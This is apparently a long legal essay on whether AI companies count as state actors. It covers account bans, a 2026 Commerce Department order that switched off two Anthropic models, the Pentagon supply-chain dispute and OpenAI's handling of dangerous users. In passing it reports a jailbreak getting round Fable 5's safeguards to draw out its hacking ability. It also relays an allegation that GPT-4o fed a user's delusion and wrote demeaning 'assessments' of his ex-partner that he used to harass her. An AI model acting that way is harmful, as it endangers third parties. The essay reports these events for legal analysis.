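The Ninth Circuit applied the public-function test to a technology company in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). PragerU, a conservative media organisation rather than a university, had posted hundreds of videos on YouTube. YouTube tagged several dozen of them as unsuitable for Restricted Mode, a setting that hides mature material and that 1.5% to 2% of users have on. It also stopped advertising on some of the videos. PragerU used YouTube's internal appeal, in which human reviewers check the automated tag, but at least some of the restrictions stayed in place.

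PragerU relied on Black's passage in *Marsh*. At oral argument its lawyer called YouTube "arguably a company country", according to Courthouse News. The judges accepted that the site might be a "paradigmatic public square on the Internet" but ruled against PragerU, in an opinion reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *YouTube Isn't Bound by the First Amendment*. They followed *Halleck* in holding that hosting speech is not a job for government alone, and they found that YouTube did not perform the functions of a town. The site's size did not change the analysis. PragerU complained about speech rather than procedure, but the state action question is the same for both. A user who challenged an automated restriction by an AI company in the Ninth Circuit would first have to overcome this ruling.

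### Applying both words to a model provider

An AI company does several things that governments also do, and a court would have to consider them separately. For each one, the public-function test requires that government has a history of doing the job ("traditionally") and that hardly anyone else has done it ("exclusively").

| What the provider does | Has government traditionally done it? | Who else has done it? |
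|---|---|---|
| Hosts conversation | Only in the sense that it maintains streets and parks | Cafés, clubs, telephone companies, websites |
| Supplies knowledge | Yes, through public schools and libraries | Publishers, private universities, doctors, lawyers |
| Judges whether a user broke the rules | Yes, in courts | Employers, clubs, landlords, arbitrators |
| Watches for threats and reports them | Yes, through the police | Store detectives, banks, security guards |
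| Decides who may have a dangerous capability | Yes, through licences | Sellers who vet or refuse customers |

*Halleck* and *Prager* largely defeat the argument that hosting conversation is a public function. The argument is even weaker for a chatbot than for YouTube, because most exchanges between a person and a model never reach the public, so a banned user is not shut out of a public forum. There is a better argument that supplying knowledge is a public function, and public schools and libraries might be enough to support it if the function only had to be traditionally public. But the function must also have been exclusively the state's, and in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) a private school's education of its students did not meet that requirement.

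A provider that bans a user for misuse is enforcing a contract by ending its own service. The process resembles a sovereign power because the provider drafts the rule, gathers evidence, reaches a verdict and imposes a penalty, but a golf club does the same on a small scale when it expels a member for cheating. Unlike the club, a provider may judge millions of strangers by machine. That is a good reason to regulate providers, but the number of people a function affects doesn't determine whether it has traditionally and exclusively belonged to the state. The electric company in *Jackson* served a whole city, and the Court still held that its termination of a customer's service was not state action.

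The argument that an AI company performs a public function is harder to dismiss when the company polices threats. The majority in *Flagg Bros.* named police protection among the functions that government has held more exclusively than settling debts, and declined to say what would follow if a city delegated such a function to a private party. A user might argue that a company is doing a detective's job when it scans private messages for signs of violence, decides which are serious and passes some to investigators. But shops and banks have long looked for crime on their own premises and reported it. An AI company also cannot arrest or search anyone, and those powers most distinguish the police from security guards. The user would have a stronger argument if a city had delegated the job or officials had directed the scanning, though official direction falls under the joint-action and compulsion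 tests.

The best candidate for a public function is probably an AI company's power to decide who may have a dangerous capability. Governments have long decided who may practise medicine, handle explosives or see military secrets. When Anthropic checks whether a security researcher's work is legitimate before relaxing its safeguards, it asks roughly what a licensing officer would ask, and a wrong decision can keep the researcher from doing their job.

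Still, a provider's refusal to supply a model differs from a state's denial of a licence. A state that denies someone an explosives licence makes it illegal for them to get explosives from anyone, but a researcher turned down by one provider may apply to a competitor or use a model with public weights. Sellers of chemicals and weapons also turn customers away on suspicion, with no duty to hold a hearing. The position would change if a statute made a provider's approval legally required to use such models at all. The company would then exercise a power delegated by the state, and Rehnquist wrote in *Jackson* that the case would be "quite a different one" if it involved a delegated power of the kind associated with sovereignty, such as taking land for public use. If government instead orders a company to withdraw a model, as with the June 2026 order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos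 5, the argument is about compulsion and does not depend on whether the function is a public one.

### The case for a functional test

*Marsh* does not fit the test that later courts have built on it. Companies ran some towns in 1946, so running a town was not exclusively a government function. Chickasaw's owner lost because the place worked like a town for the people in it. Supporters of a functional test want courts to return to that idea and look at how far a company governs the people who use its property, regardless of who has traditionally done that kind of governing.

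An AI company looks fairly governmental in that comparison. It makes the rules, searches for violations, judges them, punishes users and hears their appeals. Under Douglas's approach, a court would consider these functions together instead of asking whether each is exclusively governmental. People also increasingly study, work and correspond through a handful of models. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court described social media as "the modern public square", which suggests that the justices understand how much a person can lose by being excluded from a privately owned service. Marshall's point about variety would apply with more force if the market shrank to one or two capable models with nearly identical rules.

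Scholars have also objected to the weight that *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* gives to ownership. An American Constitution Society article on the case criticises the justices for putting property ahead of speech. The Harvard Law Review comment warns that courts may begin to ask who owns an online space, rather than whether an official controls it, as they usually have. It argues that ownership is a poor guide when it may depend on a platform's terms of service.

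Courts would probably still reject the functional argument. *Packingham* concerned a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media sites, so state action was not in dispute. Its phrase about the public square describes how people use the sites and does not determine who owes them constitutional rights. The Ninth Circuit used almost the same words about YouTube but ruled for Google. Federal trial judges in California must follow that decision, and the Supreme Court would have to abandon much of *Lloyd*, *Hudgens* and *Halleck* to overrule it.

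The dissents would not help an AI user much either. Douglas and Marshall relied on the utility's state-protected monopoly and the close regulation of its service, and Marshall added that governments everywhere either supplied electricity themselves or regulated those who did. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Halleck* relied on the fact that the city had obtained a right to use the channels through its agreement with the cable company and then appointed someone to run them. Nothing comparable links a city or state to an ordinary Claude subscription. Even the Knight Institute's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, which likens digital spaces to town halls, is mainly about spaces that government agencies and officials create on private platforms. An AI user would therefore need five justices to go further than the dissenters did in these cases.

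A practical objection to the functional test is that it has no obvious stopping point. Universities, airlines and large employers also write rules and investigate breaches, and some hear appeals, so a test that counted the steps of enforcement would cover them too. It would also make a company look more like the state for adding an appeal, which would give companies a reason not to offer one. A test based on size or dependence would avoid the problem, but judges would need to decide how many users or how few competitors are enough.

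Haygood wants more protection against large technology companies but gives up on the doctrine because he thinks the Court has limited it too much for judges to repair. He proposes an administrative remedy and a revival of the fairness doctrine, a former federal rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues from more than one side.

California is a partial exception. Its supreme court protects some speech in privately owned shopping centres under the state constitution, and it defines state action by how the public uses a place as well as by who owns it, as *State Action and the Public/Private Distinction* explains. The leading case, *Robins v. Pruneyard Shopping Center* (1979), concerned a physical mall. Volokh, a law professor who has represented Google, wrote after *Prager* that PragerU could still try its California claims in state court but would probably lose. A claim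 about procedure would be even further from *Pruneyard*, which is about speech. However, California also has a separate body of law on fair procedure that does not require state action.

### When the customer is a government agency

The public-function argument is much stronger where an AI company's model helps a government agency make decisions about people who never signed up to use it. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who needs help with washing and going to the bathroom. In 2008 a nurse assessed her and gave her 56 hours of home care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked much the same questions and typed the answers into a laptop, and an algorithm cut her care to 32 hours. Neither the assessor nor the state could explain why. Hundreds of other disabled people in Arkansas also lost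 hours.

Lawsuits in Arkansas and Idaho succeeded, largely because the states had failed to give proper notice or explain how their systems worked. The Idaho judge found that the state had made appeals harder by refusing to provide the manual for a private company's scoring tool. But the plaintiffs had sued only the agencies. Crawford and Schultz argue that this leaves an accountability gap, since the agency often knows little about a system it bought, while the vendor that designed it is not held accountable. States have tended to reply that they cannot be responsible for something they do not understand.

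They propose that courts treat some vendors as state actors. A vendor would qualify if its system supplied "the core logic, justification, or action" behind the constitutional harm, but selling an agency a word processor or a web browser would not be enough. They reach this result through the public-function, compulsion and joint-action tests, and think it fits other cases in which courts have attributed private conduct to the state.

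The public-function test is easier to meet here than in an account ban, because only government can ultimately decide who gets a public benefit. *Halleck* also gives some support, since a private body can be a state actor when government hands it a duty that the Constitution imposes, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted in its summary of the ruling. A vendor would answer that the Constitution doesn't require Arkansas to provide home care. The reply is that once a state provides it and the law entitles people to it, the state owes them a fair decision, and the vendor has taken over part of that duty.

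The vendor can also cite *Jackson* and the nursing-home case, where public regulation and public money were not enough to make private decisions the state's own. It can argue that it sold a product and the agency chose to act on the results. That argument is persuasive if officials set the criteria, understood the output and could depart from it. It is much weaker if, as in Arkansas, the staff could only read the number off the screen. Courts would need to find out how the agency actually used the system, and the vendor may resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets.

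General-purpose models make the line harder to draw than it was in 2019. Suppose a benefits office gives its caseworkers access to Claude or ChatGPT, and they use it to summarise files, much as they would use a word processor. If they start asking which claimants look dishonest and acting on the answers, the model supplies a good part of the reasoning, though its developer didn't design it for welfare decisions and may not know about this use. Under Crawford and Schultz's reasoning, a vendor that builds and sells a fraud-scoring product on top of the model looks like a better defendant than the company that trained it. A provider that customised the model for the agency would have a weaker defence.

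Vendor liability may not have done much more for Dobbs. The agency could be sued, and the Arkansas court eventually barred the use of the program. Suing the vendor as well might produce technical records sooner, and would give companies a reason to build in explanations before a state buys the system. It might also expose companies to damages that an official would escape. Officials can often claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established rights. *State Action and the Public/Private Distinction* found that lower courts have ruled inconsistently on which private defendants may claim it.

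None of this would carry over to the same company's ordinary customers. Courts decide state action by looking at the particular conduct, so a provider could be a state actor when its model cuts a disabled person's care without being one when it closes a subscriber's account.

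## The June 2026 order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the U.S. Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both models off that day for all customers, including Americans. Unlike an ordinary ban, the shutdown resulted from a government decision, so customers could at least argue that the government owed them due process.

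### Eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which took effect immediately. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Newstimes (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use either model, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it went ahead without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce fairly often sends "is-informed" letters, which privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. American sellers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment have received them about particular Chinese buyers, but Commerce had never before used one to cover every foreign national in the world.

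According to the Reuters reporter Freifeld, Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models or have them diverted to their use. He gave no evidence for this. Anthropic had to work out the rest from conversations, and gave its version in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability.

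Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports of a more serious problem, in which another American company had warned senior officials that researchers could access the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including writing working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The letter would not help anyone decide between these accounts.

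Americans lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The export rules exempt lawful residents as well as citizens, so a passport check would not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to know its customers' immigration status, and presumably that of their employees and of everyone using a product built on the models.

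On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, but Fable stayed off. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW, citing Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Because Anthropic gave something in return, the quick reversal is weak evidence that the order was a mistake.

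### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 Legion sued the government, but not Anthropic, in federal court in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to vacate the order. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

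Much of the case concerned whether Commerce had exceeded its powers, and Legion had a good argument that it had. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. Giving a foreign national compiled software also doesn't count as this kind of export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at Commerce, issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote access to software as outside its rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau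 didn't already have it.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. Still, distillation is a better reason to restrict suspicious bulk use than to cut off a few Canadian programmers.

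In a June 18 letter, some members of Congress questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

It is difficult to get any of these arguments in front of a judge. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Legion did, but that law, including its provisions on court review, does not apply to most of what Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act. A court can still hear a claim that an agency acted wholly outside its statute, though in 2025 the Supreme Court likened that kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass. Congress also has more difficulty barring constitutional claims, because courts expect it to say so very clearly. A customer's due process claim might therefore have lasted longer in court than a better argument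 about the word "export".

Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so no judge ruled on the dispute. One of its lawyers says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the question was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government did not have to answer that question, and it could presumably send a similar letter at any time.

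### When a private act belongs to the government

Legion could sue the government directly because sending the letter was plainly a government act. The state action tests matter when a user wants to hold the company to the Constitution, or to hold the government responsible for something the company did. In June the government barred foreigners but Anthropic cut off everyone, so a court might have had to decide which of them was responsible for the other users' loss of access.

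The leading case on compulsion is *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). Doctors and administrators at private nursing homes in New York decided that some patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, should move to cheaper care or leave. The state then adjusted their Medicaid payments. The patients argued that they should have had notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power, or gave "such significant encouragement" that the law must treat the choice as the state's. Approving or going along with the decision is not enough. New York required homes to place patients at a suitable level of care and could penalise those that didn't. But no rule settled what should happen to a particular patient, and the Court said the transfers depended on medical judgment. Justice Brennan, dissenting, replied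 that the state had drawn up the levels of care to save money, and that the doctors were applying its categories.

A court starts with the specific act that hurt the plaintiff, then asks who set the standard behind it and how much choice the private party had. These questions are easy to answer for foreign nationals because the government set the standard (nationality), named the two models and threatened penalties, leaving none of the decision to Anthropic.

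It is less clear for Americans. The government could say that its letter did not mention them and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. But the order took effect on a Friday evening, and if Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, it could comply only by cutting off everyone or checking everyone's nationality first. I expect most judges would hold the government responsible for Americans losing access.

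This argument gets weaker with time, though, because by the third week Anthropic might have been able to readmit people who proved their status. It already asks some users for identity documents.

A second case from 1982, *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.*, is the main authority on joint action. Lugar ran a truck stop in Virginia and owed money to his fuel supplier. The supplier told a court that Lugar might dispose of his property to escape the debt. A clerk issued a writ based only on that claim, and the county sheriff carried it out. A judge dismissed the writ 34 days later because the supplier had not shown the grounds that the statute required. The justices held, five to four, that the supplier had become a state actor by joining with officials in the seizure, unlike the storage company in *Flagg Bros.*, which had acted without any official's help.

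The justices let Lugar challenge the procedure, which the state had created, but not the supplier's misuse of it, which was a private wrong. The government could likewise argue that any shutdown beyond foreign nationals was Anthropic's own misapplication of the order. That would be a harsh reading, given how little time the company had.

Anthropic complied unwillingly on June 12 and disagreed publicly, but by June 26 its relationship with the government was closer. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A user whom Anthropic later refused could cite that commitment, but would also have to show that officials took part in the refusal. General cooperation wouldn't be enough, just as general regulation wasn't enough in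 *Jackson*.

### What a customer could claim

If Legion had continued its lawsuit and added a due process claim, it would have needed to show an entitlement under *Roth*. Its complaint alleged a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government would have looked for a clause in Anthropic's terms that let the company withdraw a model at any time. Such a clause would have made Legion's claim to Fable in particular look weak, especially as Anthropic's other models stayed available.

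*O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) is a bigger obstacle. Officials had decided that a Philadelphia nursing home no longer qualified for public payments, so its residents would have to move. The residents wanted a hearing first. The Supreme Court said that the government had acted against the home, and that the harm to the residents, though possibly serious, was indirect. By that reasoning, Anthropic could demand a hearing about Fable, but its customers could not.

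Legion could answer that this order was about the users. Lutnick restricted Anthropic because of who might use its models, and the Canadian developers belonged to the group he named. But they would have had trouble suing for themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. A foreign national living in California does have due process rights. However, courts rarely require individual hearings for a rule that covers a very large class of people, and this order covered most of humanity.

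The notice was poor. Anthropic got a letter with no facts in it, and the government sent customers nothing. They learned of the order from Anthropic's statement and could read the letter only when Bloomberg published it on June 16. In a real emergency, as when a city seizes rotten food, the government may act first and hold the hearing later. A tool for finding unknown software flaws might count as an emergency, but that would justify the first few days better than the next two weeks. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily, so the company had something like a hearing after the fact, but Legion had no part in those talks.

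Suing Anthropic would have made little sense. In *Adickes v. S. H. Kress & Co.* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a restaurant that refused service because state law or custom compelled segregation could be liable under the Constitution. But in *Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999), the Ninth Circuit declined to hold a private employer responsible merely because the government had compelled its conduct. Otherwise a company could be liable both for obeying an order and for disobeying it. Contract claims would probably fail too, since the law usually excuses a party from doing what the government has forbidden. The government was the right defendant, and customers would have sought an injunction because damages against federal agencies for this sort of harm are very hard to get.

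### Threats and requests

Officials often get a company to do what they want without issuing an order, and a user who loses out may never learn that officials were involved. The Supreme Court has addressed this mostly in speech cases.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent notices to a book distributor listing titles it considered unfit for young people. The notices thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer then called to ask what he had done about it. He stopped taking orders for the books and returned the unsold copies. The state said it had only given advice, but the Court saw a system of informal censorship. It also objected that nobody got notice or a hearing before a title went on the list. The four publishers who sued were affected through the threat to their distributor,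 much as customers would be affected by a threat to an AI company.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge companies to drop it, but may not use threats of government action to punish its speech. To identify such threats, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The association still lost its damages claim against Vullo in 2025, when an appeals court found her immune because the law had not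 been clear enough at the time.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had acted unlawfully. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts, so the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to the government. A banned AI user who suspects official pressure will usually face the same difficulty. The provider's own policy will nearly always supply an independent reason for the ban, and the company and the officials will hold the messages between them.

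On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relented over Mythos, OpenAI took a different course with its new model, GPT-5.6. It released the model only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI said it had done this at the government's request and called it the best route to wider availability. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for this kind of cooperation.

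It is unclear whether OpenAI acted voluntarily. It must have known that the same administration had forced its main rival to withdraw its best models two weeks earlier. Under *Vullo*, that context would count in favour of a customer who was left out. But the customer would also need to show that officials had conveyed a threat, and OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers. *Vullo* and *Bantam Books* are also about suppressing speech, and nobody has suggested that the government wanted to silence OpenAI's customers. A due process claim would have to meet the test in *Blum*, under which government encouragement counts only if it is strong enough to make the choice the state's.

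| What officials do | Example | Whose decision is it? | A user's best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the company to cut off access | The letter of June 12 | The government's | Against the government, if the user has a protected interest |
| Threaten the company | *Bantam Books*, *Vullo* | The government's, if the threat caused the cutoff | Against the officials, mainly where they aimed at speech |
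| Ask the company | The limited release of GPT-5.6 | The company's, unless the request hid a threat | Weak, since the user must trace the cutoff to the officials |
| Agree on safeguards with the company | Anthropic's commitments in June | Usually the company's | Weak, unless officials took part in the particular decision |
| Nothing | An ordinary ban | The company's | Contract and statute |

A court also uses state power when it orders a company to suspend one user, but that user may get to argue before the judge.

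### Anthropic's own demand for a hearing

When the June letter arrived, Anthropic was already in court against another department, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic claimed it had been denied notice and a chance to respond. It supplied Claude to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26, and the next day Hegseth announced on social media that the company was a supply-chain risk. The formal notice, dated March 3, reached Anthropic by email on March 4. Two days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within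 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, with opposite results so far. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that she found it likely to succeed on its free speech and due process claims, among others. She later gave final judgment on the main points, holding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it the process the Fifth Amendment requires before a deprivation.

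The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, disagreed. In April it refused to pause the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the department's need to manage its own AI supply during a war, MeriTalk reported. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion 2–1, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk.

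The 2018 law behind that case normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but lets an agency delay the notice for urgent national security reasons. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that Hegseth skipped the steps Congress required and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

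Anthropic's complaints about the government resemble its users' complaints about Anthropic. In its June statement, it said that a process for blocking models should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", yet its own users can lose their accounts without learning which message was the problem. Anthropic can fairly answer that the government can keep a business out of an entire market and prosecute people who disobey, whereas Anthropic can only withhold its own product. An official finding that a company endangers national security also damages its reputation in a way that an account closure, which few people hear about, does not. This answer is less convincing for a customer like Legion. If Anthropic had banned it by mistake that Friday evening, its developers would have been just as stuck, and it would have had to use an appeal form instead of going to federal court.

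On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the Pentagon case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had apparently not yet decided whether to do so. For now, one court has held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted, and another has left a nearly identical decision in force.

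## Users flagged as dangerous in Doe v. OpenAI and at Tumbler Ridge

AI companies can also make the opposite mistake and do too little about a dangerous user. The people harmed are often not customers and have no part in the user's appeal. In one recent case, OpenAI restored the account of a man who was allegedly stalking his former girlfriend. In another, it banned a future school shooter but did not call the police.

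### A ban, a failed appeal and an apology

Most of what the public knows about the stalking case comes from the woman's lawyers. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco on April 9, she sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the name Jane Doe. She had not read the man's chats, but she knew about his dealings with OpenAI because he had blind-copied her on his emails to the company. No court had tested her account when a judge first ruled on the case in April.

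Doe describes a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who came to believe, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that the model he used, GPT-4o, encouraged the delusion. After she left him, GPT-4o wrote dozens of reports on her styled as psychological assessments, one of which gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

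On August 28, 2025, OpenAI emailed the user that it was closing his account immediately for "Mass Casualty Weapons", a category it gave without pointing to any message. He appealed at once. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would not consider another appeal. The next day it wrote that it had deactivated the account incorrectly, apologised and restored his access.

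This version comes from the body of the complaint. His alleged victim's lawyers gave slightly different versions in the complaint's opening pages and in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), the request for an emergency order that followed a day later.

| | Opening of the complaint | Body of the complaint | Emergency application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appeal | Left out | OpenAI rejected it the same day | OpenAI rejected it, at a time not given |
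| Return of access | The next day | The next day, though a heading has "Two Days Later" | The next day |
| Who reversed the ban | A member of the safety team | OpenAI's emails name nobody | Nobody named |
| Violent chat titles | Already in the account when the reviewer looked | In a screenshot from about September 25 | Listed after Doe's November report, without a date |

The opening of the complaint alleges that a reviewer cleared the man although his account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe learned of these titles from a screenshot he sent her about four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, and her lawyers also cite them as evidence that he got worse after his return, so the reviewer may never have seen them. The Daily Journal reported that staff found the titles and restored the account anyway, and quoted an outside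 lawyer who called this a decision by "a human being with full information". OpenAI's emails do not show that staff had seen the titles. The company may even have been correcting a faulty classifier in bulk, as it seems to have done in June 2026.

There is also a fair chance the weapons charge was wrong. The man wrote obsessively about breathing, and his files had titles about aerosols and about millions of fetuses suffocating every night. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, Volokh guessed that "Fetal suffocation calculation" referred to a theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. A classifier built to catch chemical weapons might well flag such writing. If so, OpenAI was right to withdraw the charge, but it also gave the account back to a man who was harassing someone, which the charge didn't mention. A reviewer who considers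 only the charge in the notice can decide the appeal correctly and still return a dangerous person to the service. The alternative is to search the whole account for other violations, which means reading many private conversations of a user the company has just cleared.

OpenAI soon had better evidence. The man demanded compensation and the return of his paid plan. His emails to the Trust and Safety team linked to one of the reports, which used Doe's full name. He also wrote that his access was a matter of life or death and that he was working on 215 scientific papers. According to Doe, OpenAI treated all this as a login problem and restored the paid plan.

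On November 13 Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, naming him as her stalker, describing the reports and asking for a permanent ban. A support agent replied the next day that her message was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She heard nothing more. Over the following weeks his voicemails and texts turned into threats. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state failed to move him there in time, so on April 8 he went free and the court dismissed the charges.

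### Why the judge's order was state action

Doe's lawyers asked the court to order OpenAI to block the man, stop him from opening new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn anyone else he had targeted and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed only to suspend him while it investigated. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered that the suspension continue until a May 6 hearing and that Doe's lawyers receive the logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first heard about the situation, but Doe had written to the company five months earlier.

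The man had already lost his access, so the order's main effect was legal. Until April 13, OpenAI could choose whether to restore his access. After that, it would have risked contempt of court by doing so. Because a judge is a state official, a court order is government action even when a private company carries it out. The man therefore had constitutional rights against the order that he had never had against OpenAI's own ban.

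That is why OpenAI brought up *Packingham v. North Carolina*, which concerned a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The state prosecuted Lester Packingham, who had been convicted years earlier, for a Facebook post thanking God that a court had dismissed his traffic ticket. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down because it blocked a great deal of lawful speech to prevent some crimes, and suggested that the state could instead ban specific conduct, such as contacting a minor. OpenAI's lawyers argued that cutting a man off from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking things up, had the same defect.

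*Packingham* is only partly comparable, because North Carolina's law covered everyone on its register and much of the internet, whereas Kahn's order was based on evidence about one man and covered only his use of one company's service for about three weeks. That man could also have used a different chatbot. Still, *Packingham* suggests that a judge should first consider a narrower order, such as one that ChatGPT produce nothing about Doe, if OpenAI could make that work.

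Volokh thought the worry about speech was serious. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, he wrote that OpenAI was free to drop the man but that a court order to do so raised First Amendment questions, and he asked whether a judge could also cut someone off from Gmail. He accepted that such an emergency order might be justified, especially if a court had found that the person had committed a crime and was seriously ill. He mainly objected that the man was not a party to Doe's lawsuit and that nobody had heard his side. Doe's lawyers had not discussed the man's right to speak, and as far as Volokh could tell from his research assistant's notes of the hearing, neither had the judge.

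OpenAI raised the man's rights, but it was a poor substitute for him because it was defending itself against a claim that it had helped him harm Doe, and had little reason to dwell on evidence in his favour. A court had recently found him unfit to stand trial, so he would probably have needed someone to speak for him. Still, judges do issue emergency orders before hearing everyone affected, provided that a hearing follows soon, and a three-week suspension from a chatbot is a modest loss compared with the threats Doe described.

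The order to hand over the chat logs is harder to defend on those grounds. A judge can lift a suspension on May 6, but once the other side's lawyers have read months of private messages, nobody can undo that. Doe had a strong reason to want the logs, because they might have shown what the user was planning. Perhaps the judge could have read them first and released only the parts about Doe or violence.

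It is unclear whether the court extended the suspension on May 6, since public reporting on the case seems to stop in April.

### The ban at Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five students and a teacher at a school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, as its vice president of global policy confirmed in a letter to the Canadian minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account without reporting her to anyone.

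OpenAI's threshold for alerting police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (1News, 2026), and the company said it had not found credible or imminent planning. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some of them urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

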